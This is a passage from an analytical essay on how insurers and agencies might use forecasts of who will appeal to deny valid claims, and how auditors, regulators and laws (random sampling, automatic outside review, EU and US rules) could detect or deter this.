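Suppose a charity starts filing free appeals for patients in one county but not in the county next door. The insurer's denial rate falls from 12% to 9% in the first county and from 12% to 11.5% in the second. Subtracting the second county's drop from the first county's gives an estimated effect of the free appeals of 2.5 percentage points. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is easier to believe if they had moved together for several years.

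The insurer might also have become more generous because the new appeals revealed mistakes it didn't know about. Timing can help distinguish the explanations. If denials fell as soon as the charity announced its service, before reviewers had decided any of the appeals, the insurer can't have been learning from their results.

A change that makes appeals harder is more revealing. If a regulator halves the deadline for appealing, the insurer learns nothing new about the merits of claims, so a rise in denials the next month would be suspicious, especially if it mainly affected people who struggle to meet a short deadline.

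Other changes can produce the same pattern. Doctors may submit weaker requests once free appeals are available, or the insurer may revise its medical criteria at the same time. The auditor therefore needs dated records of individual requests and should have reviewers score a sample from before and after free appeals became available.

When a drugmaker starts paying for appeals over its own drug, an auditor could also compare one insurer's denials of that drug with its denials of similar drugs that have no such support. Asmat and Tennyson used a related approach to study changes in states' bad-faith laws, although they measured trials rather than insurers' first decisions.

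If a system's decisions become more careful when appeals get easier, its earlier decisions depended partly on how likely people were to object. This doesn't prove evasion, since the extra care may be what the regulator wanted.

### Reading contracts, targets and design documents

Documents are the best evidence of what staff intended, but they don't reliably show how many patients the system affected. An auditor should find out how staff defined an error, how they calculated savings, and whether anyone proposed checking denials that nobody had appealed. It is a worrying sign if staff compared several designs and chose the one with the fewest appeals without checking its accuracy.

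An auditor can find an incentive to evade challenges in a contract, even when nobody has written about evasion. The WISeR payment formula is an example. Targets for staff also matter, because a reviewer whose manager wants 80% of decisions upheld may behave differently from one judged on a blind check of the same cases.

Documents can also mislead. Journalists covering the UnitedHealthcare emails mistook a discussion of a system for a working one. Lawyers and investigators tend to quote the most damaging lines, so an auditor should read the surrounding messages and then check whether the institution's decisions changed after the proposal.

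Finding no incriminating documents is weak evidence that a system isn't avoiding challenges, since it can learn to do so without anyone planning it. Statistics alone, however, may not prove that an institution intended the result. Jung and colleagues note that claimants in American constitutional cases about intentional discrimination typically need documents to support the statistical evidence, so an auditor who has to prove intent will probably need both kinds of evidence.

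### Why a falling overturn rate proves little

An institution's overturn rate can fall because its decisions have improved, which is how institutions often present it, but also because it documents its wrong denials more thoroughly or because people with strong cases have stopped appealing. The rate can also change when the institution does nothing. If reviewers overturn 80 of 100 appeals, and a new appeal-writing tool then leads 50 more people with hopeless cases to appeal, the rate drops from 80% to 53%.

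A rising success rate is just as ambiguous. Clearer letters may persuade people with weak cases not to appeal, which would raise the share of appeals that succeed.

The accuracy rate of Palmetto, a contractor that reviews home health claims for Medicare, fell from 100% to 97.7% between the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, while its overturn rate on first appeal rose from 35.4% to 51.6%, according to LeadingAge, an association of organisations that care for older people. Anyone relying on the overturn rate would have greatly overestimated the decline in accuracy.

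An auditor can learn more by looking at several measures together.

| Measure | If decisions are becoming more accurate | If the institution is avoiding challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |
| Wrongful share of all denials, from random review | Falls | Falls less than the appeals suggest, stays the same or rises |
| Wrongful denials of people unlikely to appeal | Fall | Stay the same under selective correction, rise under evasive use |
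| Denial rates at equal merit scores | Similar for people likely and unlikely to appeal | Higher for people unlikely to appeal |
| Share of wrongful denials that reach a reviewer | Stays about the same or rises | Falls |
| Matching files with and without a lawyer's letter | Same result | Better result with the letter |
| First decisions after appealing becomes harder | Little change | More denials, mainly of people whom the change affects |
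| Notices | Equally clear for everyone | Later or vaguer for people who might give up |
| Reasons for refusal | Change only when the requests or rules change | Shift towards reasons with weaker appeal rights |

Only the random review row measures the harm directly. The wrongful share of denials can fall simply because an insurer issues many more sound denials, so the auditor should also compare the number of wrongful denials per 1,000 requests.

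Several signs of avoidance have innocent explanations. A software fault may make notices vague, and a new medical guideline may change the reasons given for refusals. The evidence of avoidance is much stronger if the changes happen together, mainly affect people who are unlikely to appeal, and leave more of the wrongful denials these people receive in place.

### What an outsider can learn from published data

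A researcher or journalist with only published figures can usually identify an institution that deserves investigation but can't show that it uses forecasts to avoid successful challenges. Appeal and overturn rates together give only a range for the share of denials that are wrongful. American insurers' new reports on advance approval may not provide enough data to calculate even that range, because they can leave out the number of appeals.

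The reports also combine all items and services and don't have to include reasons for denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. An insurer could approve nearly every scan and refuse most nursing care, and its report wouldn't show the difference. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight* adds that the figures can be hard to find and that insurers present them in different ways.

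The published data on marketplace plans also leave out small values, so KFF couldn't calculate how often external reviewers upheld insurers' denials in 2024. People filed at least 5,881 external appeals that year, and these appeals would best show how often independent reviewers agree with insurers.

Comparisons between insurers can still be useful. For inpatient rehabilitation, the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed ranged from 14% to 86%, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. A difference that large needs an explanation, but the insurer at 14% could be deciding carefully or rejecting good appeals. HHS OIG wants Medicare to collect records of each request, including the type of service and the contractor, which would let investigators compare more similar cases.

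Outsiders can learn much more when an agency publishes the results of random reviews. For instance, anyone can look up how often a state wrongly denies unemployment claims because of the claimant's earnings, and what kinds of mistakes it makes. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in these denials, which points to a problem with record-keeping more than with appeals.

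Hospitals can detect this more easily than most outsiders because they hold the medical files for their own patients' denials, including those they never appealed. A group of hospitals could remove the names of patients and insurers from the files, have independent doctors review a random sample, and then compare the results across insurers. They would learn how often each insurer wrongly refused their patients, but not how it treats patients of a small clinic that never appeals.

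## What reduces the reward for avoiding challenges?

Finding wrongful denials won't stop an institution from making more if the denials still save it money. In the earlier formula, the expected gain from denying a claim is *V* − *a*·*c* − *a*·*w*·(*V* + *k*). Both costs are multiplied by *a*, the chance of an appeal, so an insurer profits from refusing Daniel's valid claim when he has only a 5% chance of appealing. A remedy can protect him by making an appeal more likely or by adding a cost that the insurer pays even if he never appeals.

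### Cheaper appeals

Several organisations now use AI to write appeals. Claimable charges patients about $50. Its software drafts a letter using insurance law, medical research and earlier rulings, and the company sends it to the insurer's appeals department and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists, according to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). About 4,000 patients had used it by April 2026. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, charges nothing. Its software searches the patient's policy for the best argument, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). PYMNTS reports that Counterforce copies state regulators on its letters to alert them to patterns of denials.

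The available success rates come from the companies themselves. Claimable's co-founder reports 80%, according to Time (2026), and Counterforce reports 70% in ABC11's *RTP-based company using AI to fight health insurance denials*. These figures don't show that the software writes better appeals than people do, because Medicare Advantage insurers already reverse about four in five appealed refusals, and patients who seek out an appeal service may have unusually strong cases. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 draft requests for advance approval in 29 kidney-care scenarios. They graded the letters' accuracy and reasoning, so the study doesn't show how many an insurer would have approved.

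An insurer's incentives depend more on how many extra people appeal than on how well each letter is written. A trial could measure the increase in appeals by offering the software to a random half of patients with new denials. Claimable has only 4,000 users so far, about one for every thousand denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024 alone.

Patients also have to know about the software and be able to use it. Counterforce sends a truck with a laptop, satellite internet, a scanner and a fax machine to churches and community centres in North Carolina, where many rural patients lack reliable broadband, according to the HealthWell Foundation (2026). This helps people who can get to the truck, but Daniel, who is too ill to open his post, probably couldn't.

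Daniel would benefit more if his doctor's office filed the appeal. *Power to the Patients* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025) describes Fight Health Insurance, which is free for patients and sells a professional version to medical practices. If Daniel's clinic appealed every doubtful denial automatically, his illness would hardly affect his chance of appealing. Refusing him would still be profitable unless that chance reached the earlier threshold of about 78%. The most profitable patients to refuse would then be those whose clinics hadn't bought the software.

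### When insurers automate their replies

Insurers can use AI to answer appeals too. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted that "their AI will deny our AI", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’*. In the same article, another physician, Jeff Levin-Scherz, warned that AI could make it easier to request treatment that patients don't need, which would give insurers a legitimate reason to respond.

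In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues summarise their *Health Affairs* paper on insurers' and doctors' use of AI. They cite a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. They think AI could help patients by approving simple requests at once, completing doctors' paperwork and drafting appeals. But they write that there is still little concrete evidence of how much insurers and doctors use these tools, or how well the tools work. Fully automated rejection of appeals is therefore still a prediction.

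Making it cheaper for insurers to respond to appeals would matter most for small claims. Suppose a patient has a valid $400 claim, a 50% chance of appealing and a 95% chance of winning an appeal, and the insurer faces no penalty for losing. If an appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle, it expects to lose $40 by denying the claim. If software cuts that cost to $10, the insurer expects to gain $205 by denying it.

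For the $16,000 claim, with a 50% chance of appeal and the usual $5,000 penalty, the same saving raises the expected gain only from $5,775 to $6,020. But if the automated replies also lower the patient's chance of winning from 95% to 60%, the gain rises to $9,695. Who decides the appeal therefore matters more than what it costs the insurer to answer it.

Mello and colleagues also point out that software that helps doctors choose which denials to appeal may base its predictions on the insurer's past behavior, which rewards the insurer for continuing to refuse. For example, if an insurer has rejected nearly every appeal over a particular drug, a hospital's software may advise against appealing the next denial, even if an outside reviewer would reverse it. Gartner suggests instead predicting whether an appeal deserves to succeed under the law or policy, although that requires labels other than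 past outcomes.

### Outside review that patients don't have to request

In Medicare Advantage, denials that a plan upholds on appeal go automatically to an independent reviewer. In programmes without this rule, few patients seek outside review. In the marketplace plans that KFF studied, external appeals equalled only 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. In Medicaid managed care, patients took only 2% of upheld denials to a state hearing, according to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*. HHS OIG has recommended that states introduce automatic outside review for Medicaid too.

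Automatic forwarding makes it much less profitable to refuse someone who appeals once and then gives up. Suppose an insurer rejects half of all valid appeals, the outside reviewer reverses 95% of the valid cases it sees, and the other costs are as before. If patients have to request outside review, 4% of those with rejected appeals do so.

| Denials that reach the outside reviewer | Expected gain from denying Ruth | Expected gain from denying Daniel |
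|---|---|---|
| Only those that patients take there | $5,741 | $15,430 |
| All those the insurer upholds on appeal | −$2,878 | $14,951 |
| Every denial | −$4,450 | −$4,450 |

Forwarding upheld denials to the independent reviewer protects Ruth but barely affects Daniel, because someone still has to file the first appeal. Sending the reviewer every denial would protect both, but its workload might grow about 25-fold. It received 165,000 Medicare Advantage cases in 2022, and the plans issued about 4.1 million denials in 2024.

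The reviewer sided with patients in 3% of the 2022 cases, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. This could mean that plans had already reversed most of their bad denials or that the reviewer agreed with them too readily. The mix of cases also matters, since many concerned extras such as dental and vision care. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much forwarding helps, especially if forwarding also makes plans review first appeals more carefully, as the inspector general has suggested.

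Forwarding also misses appeals that a plan dismisses without deciding. For these, the patient has to request outside review in writing within 65 days, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. A plan could use this rule to keep a weak denial away from the reviewer. The American College of Physician Advisors alleges that some plans did something similar by refusing to process appeals. The May 2024 version of a California bill (LegiScan, 2024) proposed automatic review both for denials that an insurer upholds and for complaints still unresolved at the deadline, which would remove the advantage of not answering.

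Even automatic review can come too late. Medicare's independent reviewer has up to 72 hours to decide an urgent case and 30 days for an ordinary request for care. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* (Columbia Law Review, 2026) recounts the allegations of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff suing UnitedHealth. On December 28, 2023, ten days after she entered a nursing facility, her insurer refused to pay for a longer stay. She appealed at once, and the insurer rejected the appeal the next day. She went home on January 3, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed.

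### Applying one person's win to everyone

An institution could also be required to reopen similar cases whenever someone wins an appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 CT scans, each costing $1,000, because the patients haven't had an X-ray first, and the policy contains no such requirement. If each patient has a 1% chance of appealing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody appeals is about 1 in 23,000. If one successful appeal forces the insurer to reopen all 1,000 refusals, it can expect to pay nearly $1 million, so it gains little from predicting who will appeal.

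In the formula, this raises *k* from the penalty for one mistake to the value of every decision that relies on the same mistake. A regulator can have a similar effect without waiting for an appeal. The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing whether each treatment was medically necessary. The settlement created a fund for people whose claims the administrator had improperly denied, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The allegations didn't necessarily involve AI.

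The duty would have to cover concessions as well as rulings. Otherwise an institution could accept each loss and keep using the same method on everyone else, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt. Even then, the duty only works for mistakes that repeat, not for a denial based on one patient's missing scan.

Similar cases may also be hard to identify when a statistical model made the decisions. Two patients can receive the same low score for different reasons, and an insurer would have an incentive to define "similar" narrowly. If the winning appeal exposed an error in the data or software, the insurer could correct it and rerun all the earlier requests. But if the model was simply inaccurate for one patient, there might be no clear group of cases to reopen.

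### Keeping appeal records out of the deciding model

An institution could store its appeal records separately and bar the model that decides claims from using them. This would stop the model from looking up how often a patient or clinic has appealed, which is the most direct way to use the records to avoid challenges, but the model could still infer almost as much from other details.

In the earlier example, patients of small clinics appeal 5% of denials and patients of large hospitals appeal 50%. Suppose the insurer removes each clinic's and hospital's name and appeal history from the data, but still records whether each request arrived by fax. Small clinics fax 90% of their requests, hospitals fax 10%, and the two groups send equal numbers of requests. Patients whose requests came by fax would appeal 9.5% of denials, and the others would appeal 45.5%. The fax record alone would preserve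 four-fifths of the original difference in appeal rates.

The insurer could delete the fax record without losing much, but many other proxies are also relevant to the decision. For example, a long gap between appointments may mean that someone is too ill to travel or that they have recovered.

A proxy can also introduce bias unintentionally. KFF describes an algorithm that used past healthcare costs to estimate patients' needs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm greatly underestimated how much care they needed. A claims model that relies on a lack of past appeals could make the same kind of error, as in the clinic example.

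Strict separation also makes it harder for an insurer to learn of its mistakes, because appeals are one of the main ways it finds them. The team that handles appeals could reduce this problem by passing on what it learned from each case about the medical criteria, without saying who appealed.

Separation also doesn't make wrongful denials less profitable on average. It can stop an insurer from singling out Daniel, but as the earlier example showed, an insurer that can't distinguish him from Ruth can still profit by denying both claims.

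### Charging for mistakes found in random samples

A charge can make an unchallenged mistake cost as much as a challenged one. Suppose a regulator has independent doctors review a random sample of an insurer's denials and estimates the total number of wrongful ones. It charges the insurer $21,000 for each, the value of the treatment plus the usual penalty, and subtracts whatever the insurer has already paid after appeals. The expected gain from a denial becomes:

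***V* − *a*·*c* − *w*·(*V* + *k*)**

The chance of an appeal now affects only the insurer's expected cost of handling it. The insurer would expect to lose $4,400 by denying Ruth's claim and $3,975 by denying Daniel's. Predicting that Daniel won't appeal saves it a few hundred dollars in administration, which is too little to make the denial worthwhile.

The sample of reviewed denials has to be large. If an insurer denies 100,000 treatments that cost $16,000 each, 10,000 of them wrongly, and no one appeals, it saves $160 million on the wrongful denials. If doctors review 400 files and find that 10% were wrongful, the true share could be as low as 7%. A regulator that wanted to avoid overcharging might use that figure and charge $21,000 for each of 7,000 mistakes, or $147 million, which would leave the insurer with a gain of $13 million. With 4,000 files, the margin of error shrinks to about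 1 point, and the regulator could charge for 9,000 mistakes, or $189 million, which is more than the insurer saved. If each review cost $500, the larger sample would cost $2 million.

Existing audits rarely charge insurers this way. HHS OIG recommended that states regularly review samples of Medicaid denials, but it didn't recommend charging insurers for mistaken ones. In WISeR, the Medicare pilot described earlier, a low quality score reduces a vendor's fee by only 5–10%.

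Medicare estimates errors in dollars when its own money is at stake. CMS estimates that mistaken payments to Medicare Advantage plans came to $23.67 billion for 2023, or 6.09% of spending on the programme. Most of this was overpayment. The estimate excludes the value of care that the plans wrongly refused to their members.

Charging insurers only for wrongful denials would encourage them to approve doubtful requests, as would the very large penalties discussed earlier. Patients might then receive more unnecessary care and pay higher premiums. Reviewers would also need clear rules for cases where competent doctors disagree. The charge would make the insurer less likely to refuse Daniel, but it wouldn't get him his treatment if the insurer had already refused him and his file wasn't in the sample.

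### European rights to contest and to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An institution might try to avoid these duties by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

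The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a harmful decision's main elements and of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in it. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for these systems, possibly until December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems.

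The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. For life and health insurance, it includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment may therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act. The Act might not have covered Robodebt either, because averaging income is simple arithmetic that may not count as AI.

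Both European rights also help only people who use them. A system that predicts who will contest a decision could just as easily predict who will ask for an explanation, and Daniel would probably do neither. The Digital Services Act is stronger in this respect because it requires platforms to give users reasons for restrictions without waiting for a request.

### American laws that require human review

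US states have focused on who may refuse care. An Arizona law passed in June 2025 requires a licensed medical professional to review denied claims. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary, according to KFF. Washington's law, in force since June 11, 2026, reserves these refusals for licensed health professionals and bars insurers from using AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or changing care, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Since July 2026, Indiana has required a professional's review before an insurer uses AI to downcode a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed.

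These laws should help people who never appeal, because the review happens before the refusal. But the insurer still gains as much from a refusal, and a quick signature may be enough to comply. Cigna's reported bulk denials show how brief a doctor's review can be. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries may also sway reviewers by suggesting an answer in advance. They recommend that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI summary or a recommendation to deny.

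Even careful human reviewers could miss software being used to avoid challenges, because these laws generally let it approve requests on its own. Suppose Ruth and Daniel make equally doubtful requests. The software approves Ruth's because she is likely to appeal, and sends Daniel's to a doctor, who refuses it for a defensible reason. The doctor never sees Ruth's file, so can't know that the software treated the two patients differently.

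Some states give regulators more ways to oversee insurers. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can inspect an automated review system at any time, which could reveal whether it uses appeal history. California requires periodic accuracy checks of these systems. Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report their denials every quarter, and its commissioner can investigate a significant rise. But an insurer that refused more patients like Daniel and fewer like Ruth could keep its total unchanged and avoid attention.

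Many patients fall outside the state laws because most workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. Most of the state laws also cover only refusals based on medical need, so an insurer that cites an administrative reason may avoid the required review. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome but to preserve states' general consumer protection laws. KFF says it is unclear which insurance rules would survive.

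Ziegler argues that Medicare's rules focus too much on the procedure before a denial and lack ways to enforce good results. The article proposes that CMS collect and publish more data, help patients learn how to appeal, and require insurers to give specific reasons in denial letters. Better letters and outreach would lead to more appeals, but as described above, they would do less for patients who can't or won't file one.

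More detailed data could let regulators look for groups of patients whom an insurer often refuses and who rarely appeal. CMS (2025) has designed a process for collecting data on Medicare Advantage coverage decisions and appeals for individual services, and planned to test it with a few volunteer plans before requiring all plans to report. Regulators could use the data to choose which denials to sample more heavily, but doctors would still have to read the files to find out which patients the insurer had wrongly refused.
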